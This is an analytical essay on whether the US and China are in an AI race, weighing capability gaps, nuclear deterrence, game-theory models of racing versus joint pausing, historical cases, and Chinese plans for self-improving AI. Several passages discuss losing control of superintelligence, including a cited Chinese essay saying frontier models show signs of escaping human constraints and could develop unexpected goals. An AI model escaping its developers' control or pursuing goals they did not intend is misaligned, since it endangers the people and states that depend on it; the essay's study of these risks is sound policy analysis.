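The six months in the example is close to the real gap between the two countries. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the more recent gap between the countries. Four months corresponded to about 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

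The gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, even though private investment in AI was 23 times as high in the United States. This is compatible with a lag of months, since a small difference in test scores can take that long to make up. The Stanford report also cautions that there are growing questions about how reliable benchmarks are.

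In July Moonshot released Kimi-K3, which ranked third on one independent index, behind two American models (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose.

All these figures compare released models' test results. They leave out models that labs have built but not released, the number of chips each country has for running its models, and how far each lab has automated its research. The gap in months is also a poor measure of a compounding lead, because in the example the follower stays six months behind while the gap in capability triples. A widening gap in index points would be a better sign, provided the index can still distinguish between the top models.

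Chinese developers have stayed close behind American labs while those labs automated more and more of their work, so a lead of several months has not so far become a lasting one. This is weaker evidence about what would happen if research sped up tenfold, which no lab has yet experienced.

### Nuclear weapons and factories

Even if the leader pulled away, its rival would still have nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that these weapons would continue to protect the rival. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against those that survived. Fearon thinks that AI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to deliver either.

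A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, because nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the strike harder by using decoys, moving its forces at random and keeping its command systems off outside networks.

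A country with a missile shield would still have to defend against nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring in large quantities of drugs, they might also be able to bring in small nuclear devices. Russia's concerns about American missile defense appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. Fearon sees this as an early example of a threatened state finding a way around missile defenses.

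Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He thinks conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States. On this view, even the enormous economic growth that Aschenbrenner predicts would not let either the United States or China impose its will on the other.

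He also expects long delays between an invention and its use in war. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm in a day, but people would still have to set up production, and armed forces would have to learn to fight with it. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. These delays reduce the advantage of a six-month lead. The defender faces them too and can't build a new class of hidden launchers in that time, but it already has submarines and mobile missiles in service.

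Fearon accepts that being first could have some value. For instance, AI that improved targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and in such a conflict it could matter how quickly a country put the AI to use. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, since Fearon's obstacles are only those people can think of today. But it gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to work, and someone who took it seriously would have little reason to trust any government's plan for using such a system. Fearon similarly writes that if AI could do anything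 the laws of physics allow, racing to get it would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own leaders with it.

Defeating nuclear deterrence has the least evidence behind it of all the steps from an AI lead to a decisive advantage. A large but limited advantage in cyberattack or conventional war is much more plausible.

### Whose victory it would be

The argument so far assumes that the country that builds the AI also controls it, which Katzke and Futerman question. They don't dispute that superintelligence could overpower any military, but argue that if it could, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it. Control would also be harder to keep. For AI to give one state a decisive advantage, its capabilities would probably have to rise too fast for rivals to respond. This would leave little time to test whether methods of control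 that worked on weaker systems still worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that an intelligence explosion could open a huge gap between two countries' AI, but that neither country would have a decisive advantage if no human controlled the better system.

Katzke and Futerman note that even if the United States won and the AI did what its operators told it to, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would hold the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over foreign rivals. That would make a coup far easier. They conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy its supporters want it to defend.

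Neither paper shows that loss of control is likely, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. A reader confident that developers could keep control can therefore still believe that a national lead would last. For anyone less confident, being first is valuable only if there is also enough time to be careful.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is real, and sees it as another reason to be well ahead. He argues that a developer with a comfortable lead could use some of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving much of its compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A lead of two months, he writes, would leave no margin for safety.

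In the worked example, if the leader stops to check its systems, the follower catches up in six months, or in one month after the leak, however large the gap in capability was. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead, which is more than three times the average gap that Epoch measured.

Racing also uses up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. If a race squeezed four years of development into two, the winner would have to pause for two years to recover the lost time. They add that much safety research consists of testing for danger, and tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when it gets a bad result.

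These objections apply to gaining a lead by going faster. A country can also gain one by protecting its labs against theft, which doesn't require anyone to hurry. Aschenbrenner recommends this too. But Katzke and Futerman argue that if espionage works, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, and if it doesn't, the rival can see that it is about to lose and may use force to stop the project. The rival would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

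## When expecting a race makes racing rational

The third premise is that a country has reason to race if it believes the first country to reach RSI will stay ahead and it expects its rival to race. People who accept this often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. If they are right, an agreement to hold back would require both countries to act against their own interests. But the race may be a trust game, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

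### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

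*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, explains the difference between the games with two decisions about nuclear weapons. The first is whether to build them. Suppose a country loses 1 unit by building a bomb, but can take 2 units from its rival if it has the only one. If both build, each loses 1 unit and neither can take anything. The second decision is whether to use the bombs when each country can retaliate, but a first strike would weaken the retaliation. The table shows one country's payoffs.

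| | Building bombs (prisoner's dilemma) | Using bombs (trust game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It acts, its rival holds back | 1 | −2 |
| It holds back, its rival acts | −2 | −5 |
| Both act | −1 | −4 |

A country deciding whether to build gets 1 rather than 0 by building if its rival holds back, and −1 rather than −2 if its rival builds, so it builds either way. A country deciding whether to strike does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0 rather than −2) and to strike if its rival strikes (−4 rather than −5). This second decision is the trust game, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both striking, because in each case neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both prefer the peaceful outcome, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

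Premise 3 is true in both games, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But in a trust game a country races only because it expects its rival to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the other complies, so an agreement needs penalties that outweigh the gain. In a trust game, each side prefers to comply if the other does, so an agreement mainly needs to assure each side that the other is complying. Aschenbrenner describes a prisoner's dilemma when he argues that no safety treaty would survive the temptation to run a secret crash program. Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would be decisive, but they conclude that a race would be so dangerous that states concerned with their own survival should prefer joint restraint.

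### The prize and the risk

Which of the two games applies depends on how the prize for coming first compares with the danger of hurrying. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this to a single comparison. In its model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. If they go at the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

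Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 16, which is 20% of the 80 difference between first and second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 16 and in a trust game if it is above 16.

In this model, a country never gains by holding back alone, however great the danger of accelerating. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back while its rival accelerates reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

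Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to race until AGI arrives. Each round carries some chance of AGI, and if it doesn't arrive, both countries collect the returns from ordinary AI progress. A country might then keep its promise not to race because it fears that breaking it would set off a permanent race. This can sustain cooperation even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided each country can detect cheating and values the later rounds enough. They find that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns then count for more.

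That result depends on restraint being profitable before AGI arrives, so short timelines do not always favor racing. If faster development earns more in the meantime, as it well might for a country whose companies sell AI, a distant AGI makes restraint harder. An imminent AGI could make restraint easier, as long as both governments thought the final danger outweighed the prize.

In the RAND model, someone always builds AGI, even if both countries hold back. In the philosophy teacher's post, if both hold back, neither builds anything and the present situation continues. A country that builds alone wins unless its AI goes wrong and ruins both. Joint restraint is then stable if the probability of catastrophe times the loss it causes exceeds the probability of success times the gain from winning. For this to hold at a 1% risk, catastrophe has to be at least 99 times as bad as winning is good,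 compared with nine times at 10% and about 5.7 times at 15%.

This calculation does not include how terrible it would be to lose to China, because nobody loses if both sides really stop. A country deciding whether to break a working agreement only has to compare the present with the two possible results of breaking it, winning and catastrophe. Fear of losing is a reason to race only if the country doubts that its rival will stop.

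### How careful the racers are

Countries in a race still have to decide how much safety to give up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a random level of capability and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth something in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

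If two teams are so hostile that each considers the other's success no better than a disaster, and capability ranges from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A team has a strong reason to cut safety when it sees that a competitor is close, but is less sure that doing so would help when it knows no one's capability. With five teams, the risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67% respectively.

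Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. This excludes a country that would rather lose than run a serious risk of extinction, although some officials may well share the assumption. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

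In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. In the paper, a race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are generally more dangerous because a small cut in safety may be enough to win.

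They also find that information about a rival can reduce the danger if it shows that the countries are far apart, because they then compete less, but leads them to cut corners if it shows that they are close. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races, where a slight edge is enough to win. Chinese and American labs are months apart and publish many of their results, so by this reasoning their openness is a hazard if their race is that decisive and a benefit if luck matters more.

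Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had underestimated its rival. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program a higher priority, and the first American satellite launched four months after Sputnik. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. The cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are too few and too different to test it.

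Two other results bear on a US–China race. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each benefits less from its own caution. Even if democracies are more concerned than autocracies about avoiding disasters, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

### When a moratorium serves both countries

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in each country's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose once, either to race or to pause. The outcome depends on five quantities:

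- Δ, the capability gap, is the size of the leader's advantage in such things as compute and research. It is 0 if the countries are equal.
- W, the winner's advantage, is how much a country loses by coming second when the winner's AI is safe. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each country, measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
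- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck affects who wins.
- s is safety, the probability that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ is its rival's. If it wins, it gets 1 if its AI is safe and loses C if not. If its rival wins, it gets 1 − W if the rival's AI is safe and loses C if not. Only the winner's safety level matters, but both countries suffer if the winner loses control.

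When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the two countries are equal. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Comparing the payoffs gives four thresholds for C, two for each country.

| | It pauses if its rival pauses, once C exceeds | It pauses even if its rival races, once C exceeds |
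|---|---|---|
| Leader | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| Follower | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 |

With two equal rivals, W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. B is then 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The threshold is about 1.6 for a joint pause (1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1) and about 8.9 for pausing alone (0.85/0.15 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1).

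If losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, each country races whatever the other does. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each country does what it expects the other to do. The table shows one country's payoffs for a value of C in each range.

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
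| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust game. In the third column, premise 3 is false. A country that is sure its rival will race should still pause, because it might win safely and so prevent the rival's risky win.

In the trust game, the payoffs also determine how confident a country has to be that its rival will pause. At C = 4, pausing gains a country 0.30 if its rival pauses and loses it 0.13 if its rival races, so pausing is better if the country thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause. The worse a country thinks loss of control would be, the less confident it has to be, so this threshold falls from 79% at C = 2 to 13% at C = 6.

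Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both countries to race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Subversion requires a clear gap between the countries. If Δ = 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the leader wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even against a racing follower, because it doesn't need the extra speed and dislikes the risk. The follower then races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Below this range both race, and above it both pause, so the outcome doesn't depend on trust at any value of C.

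*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that hostility also matters. In its model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it first catches up. A capable and very hostile follower is more dangerous.

Doubts about the size of the prize make restraint easier. At W = 0.7, the loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe win, perhaps because nuclear weapons protect it or because it can copy the winner's technology. Greater uncertainty also makes restraint easier, since giving up safety then gives less of an advantage. The thresholds for equal rivals change as follows.

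| | Joint pause stable above | Pausing alone rational above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

The second and third premises are therefore linked. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser would remain secure, W is well below 1, and a smaller fear of losing control is enough to make a government prefer a joint pause.

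### Problems with the model

The most serious problem is that the pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them certainly does. The two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ affects only which country wins, although Roussel and colleagues say it represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

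Suppose instead that a country that pauses can't win, and that each country values a world without superintelligence halfway between winning and losing safely. For equal rivals with W = 1, a joint pause would be stable once C exceeded about 2.3 rather than 1.6. This agrees with the philosophy teacher's figure of 5.7, which measures gains and losses from the present situation instead of from a safe loss. More importantly, pausing alone would never be rational. At C = 4, a country would need to be 63% sure that its rival would stop, rather than 31%. A real moratorium could still serve both countries, but it would require much more trust than in the original model.

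The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, depending on the question. Those researchers were not estimating how much risk a race would add to that of careful development. The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risk. If racing gave the same advantage in speed but carried a 5% risk, the threshold for a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. At a 1% risk, it would be about 38. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be a disaster and still choose differently because one thought it much less likely than the other did.

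The model also treats each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces elections every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interests. Decision-makers may also have personal stakes in the outcome. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's post pointed out that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure aging might value building it quickly far more than the national interest alone would warrant. Extra players probably make a joint pause harder, just as they make a race more dangerous in most of Armstrong's cases.

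Allowing only one move has less predictable effects. It removes the chance to punish a cheat or build trust in small steps, but it also removes the temptation to pause and then sprint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a longer contest in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The follower can enforce the agreement by resuming the race if the leader stops sharing. When the prize for coming first is large, this works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

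Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving toward the range where a joint pause is stable. To show that people now take loss of control more seriously, they cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. These are signs of growing concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and still think that falling behind would be worse than risking loss of control. Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one. That reasoning fits both a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show what the United States would do if it believed China would stop.

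The exact thresholds therefore deserve little confidence. The broader result is more reliable because several models with different assumptions lead to it. If governments take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, two self-interested countries can prefer a joint pause to winning a dangerous race, but each still has good reason to race if it expects the other to.

### How a false expectation can start a race

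In a trust game, a country can start a race by underestimating its rival's willingness to pause. In the original model with equal rivals and C = 4, the United States will race unless its officials think there is at least a 31% chance that China would pause if the United States did. If China would in fact pause but the officials put the chance at only 20%, the United States will race, and China then does better to race too. Both end up with −0.18 instead of the 0.50 they would have received if both had paused, and the officials can cite China's decision to race as proof that they were right.

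Political scientists call a similar problem the security dilemma. What one country does to protect itself can make another feel less safe, especially when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. The other country responds, and its response seems to confirm the first country's fear, so the two can end up in a contest that neither wanted.

AI makes this kind of misunderstanding easy. A data center that serves customers or defends networks against hackers can also train a system that attacks networks. Rendall and colleagues point out that, unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a policy one side regards as reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other. American export controls could work this way. Washington may intend them to preserve its lead, while Beijing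 may take them as a reason to develop its own chips and models faster.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way spreads. They recommend sharing AI safety research partly because this would signal that a country wants to avoid a race. They compare it with the American decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing helps in a trust game because neither country has to give up its chance of winning.

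The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows the damage a false estimate can do. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but instead of giving up, the United States quickly built up its own force. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building anyway, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

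The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, also began from fear of a rival. American officials did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb, and this uncertainty encouraged them to put speed ahead of safety. Some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team found that ignition was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller and others remained uneasy until the first test.

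Germany never built an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and it carried out its first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The original reason for hurrying had disappeared by then, but the organization, the money and the war with Japan remained.

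The Manhattan Project is a good example of a country racing a rival that was barely competing, and continuing after the original reason for the race was gone. It is a weaker example of a self-fulfilling race, because the Soviet Union, then an American ally, responded by building a bomb, while Germany did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. An American AI program aimed at China might similarly end up helping someone else.

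The comparison with AI also fails in other ways. The United States was at war with Germany, so assuming the worst was more reasonable than it would be with a major trading partner, and neither side could have offered the other a credible pause. The Americans also knew little about the German program, whereas Chinese labs release many of their models for anyone to test. Those releases show what the labs can do, but not what they have withheld or what the Chinese government intends.

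The dangers differ too. The physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and their answer was reassuring, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of superintelligence. If the physicists had found a 15% chance of destroying the world, even a country afraid of a German bomb might have preferred that neither side build one.

The Manhattan Project was a government program, so the president could have ended it once he was satisfied that Germany had no bomb. Private companies are building frontier AI, and they have commercial reasons to continue regardless of what Washington learns about China.

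## Whether China is racing to self-improving AI

The fourth premise is true only if each country thinks that RSI is near and that the first to reach it will stay ahead, and is speeding up its own work as a result. Some Chinese companies now come close to meeting these conditions, and several say openly that they are trying to build AI that improves itself. The Chinese government does not meet them, judging by the public evidence. It wants China to lead in AI and has begun to name AGI in its plans, but it puts much more effort into getting AI used, and its main plans do not treat RSI as something that would give the first country a lasting lead.

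A Chinese chief executive's ambitions for AI are weak evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders have decided, though many arguments about China's intentions don't distinguish the companies from the government. China's supply of chips limits how fast either can move.

### What the leadership plans

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan for spreading AI through research, industry, consumer products and public administration. The plan aims for uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. It does not set AGI as a goal. Since the targets measure use, China could meet them with models well behind the frontier.

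*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, nevertheless presents the plan as a step toward AGI. It cites the State Council's calls for large models for science, companies built around AI from the start, and AI agents in public administration. All of these would need capable general models, but the cited passages don't include a call for a system that can do most cognitive work as well as people can.

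Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the American sense, or it can mean general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks but not necessarily as well as people. The Jamestown Foundation traces China's pursuit of AGI to a 2017 national plan that referred to "general" AI. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers in 2017 could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI.

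Qian, who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, no longer thinks this reading is safe. In the March 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government says it will "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI, and it promotes general-purpose large models in a separate sentence, so the two terms can't mean the same thing. This is a firmer commitment to AGI than anything in AI Plus, but only to exploring it. The government has many nearer-term problems it wants AI to solve, and Qian notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

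Some local governments moved earlier. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI, and in 2023 it adopted measures to pool computing power, assemble open training data and look for new routes to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui province each held a national competition in "general AI", but officials there seem to have used the term loosely. Both competitions were for applications, and Inner Mongolia paired its competition with a center for bringing general AI into industry.

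Xi Jinping has come closest to saying that being first matters. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Zheng Nanning, a professor who takes AGI seriously and thinks of it as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed that meeting, so China's leaders have at least heard about AGI. But Xi had spoken in similar terms in 2018, when he called AI a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In both speeches he also wanted China to control the underlying technology itself. He could want all of this without believing that a single breakthrough would permanently settle the competition.

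The government also plans new AI rules. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. This is only slight evidence against a race that disregards safety, because a government can regulate what companies release while urging them to advance, and common standards can help an industry grow.

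### A warning about an intelligence explosion

On November 16, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

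Matt Sheehan, an American researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The same post cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers read *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

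The rest of the essay supports the stronger translation. In the paragraph before the warning, 青原 writes that the most advanced autonomous agents already show signs of continuing self-evolution, and that traditional ways of assessing technology can't predict the limits of their abilities. So 青原 probably meant more by "explosion" than a busy period for the industry.

It is harder to tell how far the warning reflects the leadership's views. The essay builds its recommendations around a speech Xi gave in July, but the passages it quotes are much milder. Xi spoke of great opportunities, of "governance challenges" and of keeping AI safe and controllable. The warning about human survival is the author's own, and it is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by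 mistake. However, the journal's website, 求是网, republished that part of the essay on November 27 as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) with the warning intact, which suggests the journal did not consider the sentence a slip.

Official media had already covered the subject. In January *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI scientist Zeng Yi. The state-run *China Daily* has also carried an interview whose subject sharply distinguished AGI, an information-processing tool with broad uses, from superintelligence, something like a living being whose thoughts people might not understand and would find hard to control. By October the government had also released a safety framework that warned of a self-accelerating trend in AI, according to *What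 happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

Official Chinese opinion on the dangers of AI has wavered. In September, China dismissed American executives' warnings that AI might destroy humanity as "fearmongering". *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, suggested that Beijing was more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in the same newspaper a day earlier, reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers the Americans described.

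In the *Qiushi* essay, 青原 treats an intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone and never suggests that the first country to set one off would gain by it. 青原 asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment within safety limits that nobody may cross, but does not call for slowing down. 青原 also complains about "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The essay's proposals for cooperation begin with subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because 青原 thinks broad agreement is out of reach for now.

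If China's leaders share this view of the danger, they are closer to a trust game than to a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that fears an uncontrolled AI has a reason to prefer joint restraint. The essay makes it more likely that they share this view than it looked a year ago, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is, or what they would do if they expected the United States to keep racing.

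### What the companies attempt

Chinese executives have been blunter than officials. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was ASI. According to Qian's summary, Wu expects AI that works in enough real settings to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data collection and upgrade its own model design until it surpasses what people taught it. Wu's company sells AI models and cloud computing, so his statement is not enough to establish what the Party and the state believe, although the Jamestown Foundation takes it as a sign that they now see general intelligence as attainable and necessary.

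More Chinese AI developers began talking about self-improvement in 2026. Luo Fuli of Xiaomi spoke of "self-evolution" in March. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement (RSI) "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. In June, Chow described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improvement. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), regards RSI as a critical path to AGI and also expects it to create new risks for human oversight.

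In September 2026 Zhipu raised about 33.5 billion yuan ($5 billion) by selling new shares and convertible bonds, partly to fund a system it calls "fully self-training". The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, quotes the allocation from the company's stock exchange announcement. About 60% of the net proceeds, or HK$23.5 billion, will go to that system, the next model in Zhipu's GLM series, and the computing infrastructure for training and running its models. Zhipu did not say how much of this is for self-training, although QbitAI described the full 60% as aimed at a single goal, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Another 15% is for expansion, investments and acquisitions, and 25% is for working capital and other corporate purposes.

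The totals do match the company's figures. 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026), a notice based on the company's announcement of the completed sale, reports net proceeds of HK$15.7 billion from shares and US$3.0 billion from bonds. Together these come to roughly HK$39 billion, and 60% of that is about HK$23.5 billion.

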